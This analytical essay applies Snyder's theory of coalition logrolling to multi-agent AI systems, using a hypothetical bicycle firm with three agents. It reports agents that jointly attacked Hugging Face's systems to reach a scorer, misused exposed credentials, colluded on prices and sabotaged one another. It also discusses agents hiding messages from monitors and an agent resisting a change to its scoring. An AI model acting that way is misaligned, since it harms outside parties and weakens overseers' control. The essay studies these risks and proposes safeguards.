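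METR found a few explicit exchanges of favours, but they made up a very small minority of the messages. In one, an agent asked another to help maintain a file it needed, in case it crashed, and offered the same help for the same purpose in return. Most agents simply gave their discoveries away, even when this did nothing for their own tasks, and METR did not notice any trying to live off the work of others. Agents had asked for help without offering anything in return even before the attack. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a note from May in which an agent asked others to upload a missing file and offered nothing for it.

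Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the others something about the scorer. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters to find volunteers. One recruiter told a reluctant agent to honour its commitment, saying that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the results would save hundreds of others. Unlike factions that logroll, the volunteers got no support in return for backing something they had reason to oppose. They were often giving up less than it seemed, since many believed they would fail anyway. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment abandoned its own attempt at it shortly before submitting its answer, because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

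In Tokyo or Berlin, a faction with a veto could ask for something in return for lifting it, so vetoes are another place to look for trading among agents. In one case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use, and asked the group for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would deceive a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The second agent didn't ask for anything in return for lifting its veto.

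Copying explains the agents' behaviour better than trading does, but it is hard to distinguish from a shared objective. METR counted 533 agents active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent joined the attack, most of them soon after one agent announced a way into Hugging Face's systems. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its instructions but noted "task impossible, peers doing it". Anderson takes such reasoning as a sign that bad behaviour spread from agent to agent. He adds that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have given them an excuse rather than a new aim.

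Copies of one model may also act alike without imitating each other. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their version of the code the same name. Hundreds of near-identical agents that read the same announcement might all have decided to attack even if none had known what the others were doing.

METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one label. The labels suggest that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. Since that last label combines gifts with exchanges, probably even fewer had a reason to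 trade. METR did not check the labels in detail, but they are unlikely to be so wrong that the agents were striking bargains rather than pursuing a common search for the scorer.

Obedience may also have played a part. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that the agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained models to work under an orchestrator. An agent with that training might treat a message from an unfamiliar agent as an order. In the coalitions Snyder describes, each group knows what it wants and demands something in return for cooperating. Agents that readily take orders would have less need for logrolling.

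An agent can be willing to trespass without being part of a group. OpenAI reports that in May, an agent looked for a missing file on Hugging Face by using an access credential that someone had left exposed. This was much milder than what happened in July, and it involved no bargain with other agents. The group mattered more for what the agents could do than for what they were willing to do. METR thinks that together they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

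### Groups that behave worse than their members

Anderson cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that organisations of AI agents often behave more unethically than a single agent using the same underlying model. This is the right comparison for the claim of sole control, because it shows how a group's behaviour differs from what its members would do alone. But the difference may arise because the task is divided so finely that no agent sees the harm in it, because the agents defer to a manager, or because they trade favours. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to keep the task the same and vary what the agents could offer one another.

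Dividing tasks among AI agents has already caused harm outside the laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and given them to separate Claude agents. The agents did not have to want the campaign to succeed, or even recognise it, to carry out their pieces. The hackers set its objective, so the agents had nothing to bargain over.

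Anderson also cites a result about *corrigible* agents, which let the people in charge correct them or shut them down. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent is. This might happen without a deal between the agents. Suppose, as an invented example, that two agents each stop when their operator tells them to, but each is also assigned to restart the other after a failure. If the operator stops the first agent, the second may restart it before the operator can stop the second. The operator then can't shut the system down, even though both agents have followed their instructions.

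Agents can also all end up worse off without making any agreement. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Every agent would have done better if all had made requests less often. The waste resembles an arms race more than a coalition, because each agent was responding to crowding that the others had caused.

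### Whether agents keep their promises

The July round of Vending-Bench Arena gives little reason to think that one agent could rely on another to return a favour. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also reports. According to TechFeed, Sol still came first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. One round isn't enough to tell whether breaking the agreement made Sol more money, but it evidently did not ruin Sol.

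Cooperation failed when Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoners' dilemma and could talk between rounds. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. The threat of punishment in the next round doesn't deter cheating if all the players cheat together.

Other agents did keep their word. The Mythos 5 agents that lost the programming contest accepted the result, even though it meant abandoning their only task. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent promised to run a risky experiment, tried to put it off, and decided to go ahead after another agent reminded it of the promise.

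Different circumstances could account for this. The vending models came from rival companies and competed for money, whereas the agents in the programming dispute were copies of one model and had just been through a damaging fight. A price agreement is fairly easy to police, because a model soon loses sales when a rival cuts its price. If models break even agreements of that kind, they will probably find it harder to rely on a promise to support an unrelated project weeks later.

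### Exchange, imitation, shared objective or open conflict

The table sorts the episodes by what best explains them and sets each against the conditions for logrolling.

| Episode | Best explanation | Different objectives? | Support in return for support? | Who else paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights over the shared program | Open conflict | Yes | No | The users, while the fighting lasted |
| Contests between Mythos 5 agents | Exchange | Yes | Partly: each agreed to accept defeat if the others would | The losing agents' users |
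| Price cartels | Exchange | Yes, each seller's own profit | Partly: restraint on prices in return for the same | Simulated customers |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Shared objective, probably with some imitation | Only on paper | Very rarely | Hugging Face |

No episode is a clear case of imitation alone. The closest is that of the agents that joined the Hugging Face attack late, but they also wanted what the others were looking for. The results of Shen and colleagues and of Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond do not belong in any one row, because they concern how a group's behaviour differs from that of its members, not what the members gave each other.

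The most harmful episode involved almost no exchange, and the clearest exchanges concerned a single issue. Snyder's theory requires agents with different aims to support one another's separate projects and, as a result, do more to outsiders than any of them had wanted. None of these cases showed that combination.

A small change to Anthropic's experiment could test for logrolling. Researchers could give two agents two shared programs to change, both of which a third user depends on, with each agent caring mainly about a different program. Either change alone would inconvenience that user, and the two together would stop the user's work. If each agent helped with the other's change, but stopped helping once its own project was no longer at stake, the researchers would have found logrolling.

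## Does the argument carry over to AI systems?

Nobody appears to have published an application of Snyder's theory to AI systems. The following argument is an inference from his theory and from the theory of vote trading. It has six premises:

1. The components have separate and concentrated stakes.
2. They can make exchanges and enforce them.
3. Much of the cost falls on outside cost-bearers.
4. No part of the system both weighs the total and can refuse it.
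5. Outsiders respond to the sum of the provocations.
6. Errors about the cost persist because they suit the coalition.

If all of these premises are true of an AI system, it may enter conflicts that no component would have started if it had controlled the system alone. The first four premises explain why the system does too much. Outsiders' response turns this overreach into a conflict, and persistent errors keep the conflict going after the losses become visible.

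The German case suggests that overexpansion does not always require factions to trade support, since the General Staff did not need anyone else's consent for its war plan. AI components that can each act alone might likewise together cause a conflict without making any deal. Preventing trades therefore helps only where components need one another's consent.

### Three agents and one rival

Suppose a firm that makes electric bicycles has given three jobs to language-model agents. It scores the purchasing agent on cheap supplies, the pricing agent on market share, and the security agent on how well it keeps automated programs from copying the firm's data. Each agent plans a demand on the same rival:

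- The purchasing agent wants the rival to give up half the batteries it has reserved at a supplier they share. Otherwise it will outbid the rival for the whole supply.
- The pricing agent wants the rival to stop rewarding shops that sell only its bicycles. Otherwise it will undercut the rival in its main market.
- The security agent wants the rival to stop collecting prices from the firm's website. Otherwise it will block all the rival's connections, including those that both firms' dealers use to place orders.

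A measure goes ahead if two of the three agents approve it. Each measure is worth 6 to the agent that proposes it and -1 to each of the other two. For example, lower prices bring in more orders, so the purchasing agent must find parts at short notice. If each agent approved only the measures that benefit it, every measure would fail by two votes to one. But the purchasing agent can approve the pricing agent's plan, the pricing agent can approve the security agent's, and the security agent can approve the purchasing agent's. All three then pass, and each agent gains 6 from its own measure and loses 2 from the others.

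The rival's response costs the firm money too, and none of this cost appears in any agent's score.

| Demands made | Agents' combined gain | Cost of the rival's response | Firm as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| All three | 12 | 30 | −18 |

The rival would respond to one demand with an angry letter and to two by hiring lawyers. When all three arrive within a month, it concludes that the firm is trying to destroy it, so it sues and starts selling below cost. The firm loses 18, although each agent's score rises by 4. An agent in sole control would have made only its own demand, scored 6 and avoided the fight.

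### Separate stakes

Firms have ordinary reasons to build agents like these. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* predicts that business units will automate their own work independently. When the firm hires someone, a personnel agent must deal with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up pay. A purchasing department will probably judge its agent by how much money it saves.

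One objection is that a system trained on one overall objective has no factions. This is correct if the system's parts care only about that objective. If the three agents cared only about the firm's total profit, each would count the full cost of the rival's response, and none would want a programme that loses 18. They might still attack the rival if a fight were profitable, but they would then be a unified aggressor, whose behaviour Snyder's theory would not help to explain.

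However, developers may find it hard to build a system that fits the description. Suppose the firm's annual profit varies by 500 for reasons unrelated to batteries. A purchasing agent that saves 6 can hardly learn from the profit figure whether it did well, so its developers will be tempted to score it on savings. Agents with the same training may also still pursue different objectives at work. In Anthropic's experiment with the shared program, copies of one model sabotaged each other because they had incompatible instructions.

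The firm could make this premise false by scoring each agent on how much its actions change the firm's total. The third demand lowers the total from 2 to −18, so the agent proposing it would lose 20 and drop the demand. To do this, the firm has to estimate what would have happened without the demand.

### Exchanges between agents

Some language-model agents have already colluded on prices in simulations. Drexler made the most developed argument that designers can prevent such collusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and restated it with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

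Drexler considers superhuman AI systems that answer people's questions and check one another's answers. A common objection is that such systems would collude to deceive people. He replies that collusion depends on conditions designers can control. The table compares his conditions with the firm's arrangement, assuming the firm built all three agents on the same model.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | The firm's agents |
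|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Three |
| A plan that works if only some take part | A plan that fails if anyone defects | Two approvals are enough for each measure |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Same model, different objectives |
| Free communication | Limited channels | They can message one another |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions that others can't easily observe | Regular votes, which all can see |
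| Shared knowledge of these conditions | No such knowledge | All know the approval rules |

The firm chose conditions that make collusion easy, but Drexler argues that developers often have practical reasons to choose the opposite. To get reliable answers, they want several different systems to propose solutions, critics to look for faults, and few connections between the parts. If they also use a fixed model that keeps no memory of earlier problems, the parts cannot return favours in later decisions.

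This advice suits systems that answer questions better than agents that run a department. A purchasing agent needs to remember last month's contracts, but the same memory lets it keep track of favours. Diversity is also less effective against logrolling than against joint deception. Agents with different priorities may find it harder to agree on a common lie, but those differences make trading favours worthwhile. A better safeguard is an agent whose objective opposes harmful deals, such as a critic rewarded for finding measures that cost the firm more than they bring in.

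Some safety researchers expect sufficiently intelligent systems to get around any such arrangement. If twenty systems can all do better by cooperating, they may predict one another's choices well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages. This worry is serious for a few similar, very capable systems that deal with each other repeatedly, but weaker for a large, varied group in which any member can gain by exposing the others. The evidence from present agents is mixed. Anthropic's sellers matched one another's prices without a private channel, while GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed.

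A secret ballot would make promises harder to enforce, because agents could not see whether their partners had kept them. But it works poorly with only three agents, because if the pricing agent's plan fails, that agent can work out that the purchasing agent didn't approve it.

### Costs that no agent pays

AI agents do not share in the losses their actions cause unless someone arranges it. Prussian landowners paid some taxes and could lose their estates if the country was defeated in war. But if the firm goes bankrupt, the purchasing agent's score stays the same unless its developers have included the firm's losses in it. Agents with no share of the losses never reach the point at which coalition members would refuse a deal.

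But developers also train language models to avoid harming people, and a model may decline to do harm even when the damage doesn't lower its score. This restraint is unreliable. One agent in the Hugging Face incident vetoed a plan to deceive a real person, but most of the agents joined the attack. Restraint may also fail when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Competing for batteries, cutting prices and blocking automated programs are common business practices, and an agent that examined each demand separately might not object to any of them.

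Suppose the firm divides the cost of the rival's response equally among the three agents. If all three demands go ahead, each agent gains 4 and pays 10, so all of them refuse. With two demands, each sponsor gains 5 and pays 2, so the two would still make a deal, although the firm does better with one demand than with two.

The scores would still not include losses to the rival, its employees and its customers. To make the premise false for them too, the firm would have to count those losses, which it has little reason to do unless the law makes it pay.

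### Someone who can refuse

Within a single firm, the best objection to the argument is that the firm has much more control over its agents than Wilhelm II had over his admirals. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this *singular governance*, in which one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system. The firm's manager can cancel the agents' demands or switch the agents off. No agent can bring down the management by resigning, the way Japan's army could bring down a cabinet.

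The manager's authority to refuse the combined programme is of little use, though, if she sees only its parts. Suppose she receives 200 approved measures a day and spends half a minute on each. The demands on the rival come from different departments on different days, and each already has two approvals. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene.

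When agents belong to different organisations, there may be nobody with the authority to refuse their demands. Under *federated governance*, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and no single organisation can control all the agents. Open environments, such as the public internet, have no central authority. If the purchasing, pricing and security agents belonged to three different firms on a shared sales platform, each firm could withdraw only its own agent's demand.

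Olson's idea of an encompassing interest, from *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), suggests giving the power to refuse to someone who bears a large share of any loss to the whole. The firm could, for example, add an executive agent whose score is a tenth of the firm's total result. This agent would score 0.3 if it approved one demand, 0.2 if it approved two and −1.8 if it approved all three, so it would approve one and refuse the other two.

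The executive would need its own source of information. If it relied on each agent to estimate the likely harm from that agent's own demand, it would add up three low estimates and fail to foresee the fight. It would also need to be independent of the agents. An executive that was rewarded whenever its agents completed tasks would have a reason to grant their demands, much like Snyder's heads of government.

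An interest in the whole firm does not extend to people outside it. If driving the rival out of business would cost the firm 5 and bring in 20, this executive would approve it. Olson's remedy can stop the firm from ruining itself, but it protects outsiders only to the extent that harming them also hurts the firm.

### How outsiders respond

The harm in this example depends on how the rival responds. If each demand cost the firm only 1, regardless of what else the firm did, all three would cost 3 and leave the firm 9 ahead, so the agents' trading would have benefited it.

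The rival cannot see the bargaining inside the firm, so the three demands look like one plan, and it has good reason to respond to them together. AI agents could make this worse because each can send its demand as soon as it has approval. Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of agents might develop goals that nobody can ascribe to any individual agent. Here the rival infers that the firm wants to destroy it, though none of the agents has that goal.

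The firm could explain that the demands are unrelated, but a firm that wanted to destroy its rival would say the same thing. In Fearon's account, states face the same problem when they have reason to bluff.

On the other hand, the rival may be as divided as the firm. Its supply manager might deal with the batteries, its sales team with the prices and its IT department with the website, without telling each other. The rival might also be too weak to fight and give way on everything. But a hostile coalition can form even if each outsider responds to only one provocation, as Russia and Britain largely did in Germany's case.

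The firm could send all its demands on competitors through one office, which would file them by target instead of by department. The office would notice that three demands were about to go to the same competitor and hold two back. This would delay some harmless measures, but the competitor would no longer face all three demands at once.

### Convenient errors

*Risk Analysis Techniques* describes *conformity bias*, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently. Agents built on similar models may also share weaknesses. Suppose the purchasing agent writes in a shared file that the rival always backs down. The pricing agent cites the file to support its plan, and the security agent cites both the file and the plan. The manager sees three agents agree, although the pricing and security agents are only repeating the purchasing agent's claim.

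A shared error like this is not necessarily a strategic myth, because Snyder's argument depends on errors that consistently favour the groups in power. Conformity could just as easily spread an exaggerated fear of the rival, which would lead the agents to do too little. The false belief behind the attack on Hugging Face benefited none of the agents that held it. Of the six premises, this one has the least evidence from AI systems.

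Training could create the missing bias without any agent setting out to deceive. Suppose the firm regularly retrains its agents on records of measures that won approval. Those records often include the claim that the rival will give in, because measures presented with that claim tend to pass. The agents then learn to make the claim whether or not it is true. The younger officials Snyder describes absorbed their elders' doctrine in a similar way, but they believed it, while an AI agent may only repeat the claim.

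To prevent this, the firm could use a separate forecaster that proposes no measures and is scored only on accuracy. It would predict the rival's response to each measure, and the firm would later compare the prediction with what the rival did.

The firm could also ask each agent for predictions and apply Snyder's test of who holds which belief. If the purchasing agent underestimates the cost of its own demands but accurately judges the cost of the pricing agent's demands, its interest is probably causing the error. If it underestimates both equally, it has more likely misjudged the rival.

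### Trading as a merit

Trading can also be a reason to build an agent from parts. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) ask how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. They propose imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. Before voting, the delegates may trade votes, suggest new options and make deals.

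In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She enjoys the pie most and the curry least. Her parliament has 100 delegates:

| Moral theory | Delegates | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pie |
| Pigs matter too, but clams don't | 30 | Linguine |
| All animals matter | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

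The largest group favours the pie, and half the delegates consider the linguine permissible. Newberry and Ord still think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it.

They reach this result by proposing an unusual voting rule, under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even ten delegates can then give an option the others dislike a one-in-ten chance of winning, so the majority has reason to bargain with them.

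The same rule would help C in the example of the naval base and the protectorate. If A and B voted for both projects and C voted for neither, there would be a two-thirds chance of both going ahead. On average, A and B would gain about 1.3 each and C would lose about 5.3. All three would do better by agreeing to choose either the base or the protectorate by a coin toss. A and B would then gain 2 each on average, and C would lose 3.

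A lottery may also select an option that hardly anyone supports. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord suggest letting the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, then choosing the option with the most votes. They can stipulate that imaginary delegates never discover that the lottery isn't used, but real AI agents with records of past votes might well work it out.

In Kira's parliament, the delegates may care about those harmed by a decision. Pigs have no seats, but 40 delegates count their welfare and another 20 oppose eating pork on principle. In the bicycle firm, no agent's score includes the rival's losses or the firm's legal bills. The lottery would not help there, because all three agents prefer making all three demands to making none. The firm would have to add a delegate for the people who would lose money.

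### Rules against harmful deals

The last chapter of *Myths of Empire* covers antidotes to overexpansion as well as its origins. Snyder's comparison of political orders suggests two antidotes, giving power to the people who pay for expansion and debating strategic myths openly. The bicycle firm could apply these by letting its legal and finance departments suspend any agent's plans and by having an outside auditor publish an independent estimate of the costs, though the rival's workers would still have no say.

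Researchers could use remedies like these to test the premises by running a simulated firm many times and changing one rule at a time. If the firm still got into fights after they prevented trading, then trading was not necessary for those fights.

Most American state constitutions restrict a bill to one subject, partly to stop legislators from combining measures that could not pass separately. Such a rule would not stop the firm's agents, who traded votes on three separate measures. It might even help them, because a manager who reviewed one subject at a time would be less likely to notice the total.

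Separate decisions can also prevent useful compromises. Newberry and Ord point out that deciding separately may lead to a series of choices that every delegate considers worse than some other series. A delegate who cares little about today's question cannot give way in return for support on a later one that matters more to them. Deciding everything at once would solve this, but the decision would be too large to work out in practice. A reasonable middle course for the firm is to consider together all the measures that affect the same outsider.

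A unanimity rule would let C veto the deal between A and B. C could also veto the base alone, which would leave C worse off by 3 but the whole better off by 1, unless A compensated C for agreeing. Deadlock becomes more likely as the group grows. Suppose each agent approves a measure nine times out of ten, independently of the others. In a group of ten, a sponsor would get all nine of the other approvals it needs only 39 per cent of the time. In a group of twenty, that falls to 14 per cent.

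A unanimity rule may encourage logrolling, because agents can trade support to escape the deadlock. All three of the firm's agents gain from the full set of demands, so they would all approve it. The rule protects only those who have a vote. It can also prolong a harmful measure if stopping it requires everyone's consent, so the firm should let any one agent stop a measure.

Charging each sponsor the full cost its project adds deals with the problem more directly. In the example of the naval base and the protectorate, the sponsor of the first project would pay 9 and go ahead, because the project is worth 10 to it. The sponsor of the second would have to pay 15, so it would drop the project.

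For the bicycle firm, the charge should cover the costs to the other agents as well as the rival's response. The charge would be 3 for the first demand, 7 for the second and 26 for the third. Each demand is worth 6 to its sponsor, so only the first would go ahead. The firm would then gain 3, the most it can get.

Whoever applies first gets the lowest charge, so every agent has a reason to rush. If the firm instead charged each sponsor what its demand would add to the other two, each would face a charge of 26, all three would withdraw, and the firm would lose the one demand worth making. The firm could avoid both problems by auctioning the first place. But someone would still have to estimate the costs before the rival responded, and the sponsors would argue for low figures. The charge would protect outsiders only if it included their losses.

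### Where software differs from a state

Historians have only partial records of what the German and Japanese factions told one another, and they cannot rerun the tariff votes without the fleet. A firm can keep every message between its agents. It can also restore the agents to an earlier state, withdraw the security agent's demand and see whether that agent still supports the battery plan. This would be far better evidence of trading than historians have for any of Snyder's cases. However, Reid and colleagues warn that agents might coordinate by hiding messages in ordinary text, which inspection could miss.

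A firm can also retrain or replace its agents, which would have been a drastic step with Prussia's landowners. But if it keeps the same scores, the new agents will have the same reasons to trade. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems are easy to duplicate. A firm can therefore run many copies of a good critic, but any fault in the critic will appear in every copy. A software company that sold the same three agents to a thousand firms could likewise reproduce the same harmful bargain in each of them.

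The analogy's biggest weakness is that AI components have no careers or estates to protect. Tirpitz had spent years on his fleet, and a landowner could not easily move his money out of grain. The purchasing agent's stake in the batteries is a scoring rule that its developers can change, though the agent might resist if it learned that the change would stop it from completing its task. In many of the truces in Anthropic's experiment, agents stopped fighting and asked for a human to intervene. Tirpitz seems unlikely to have backed down in this way.

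The people responsible for the agents do have careers. If the head of purchasing earns a bonus from her agent's savings, she has a reason to oppose a scoring rule that counts the rival's response against it. She and the head of pricing, whose agent would face the same rule, could trade favours over how the firm scores its agents.
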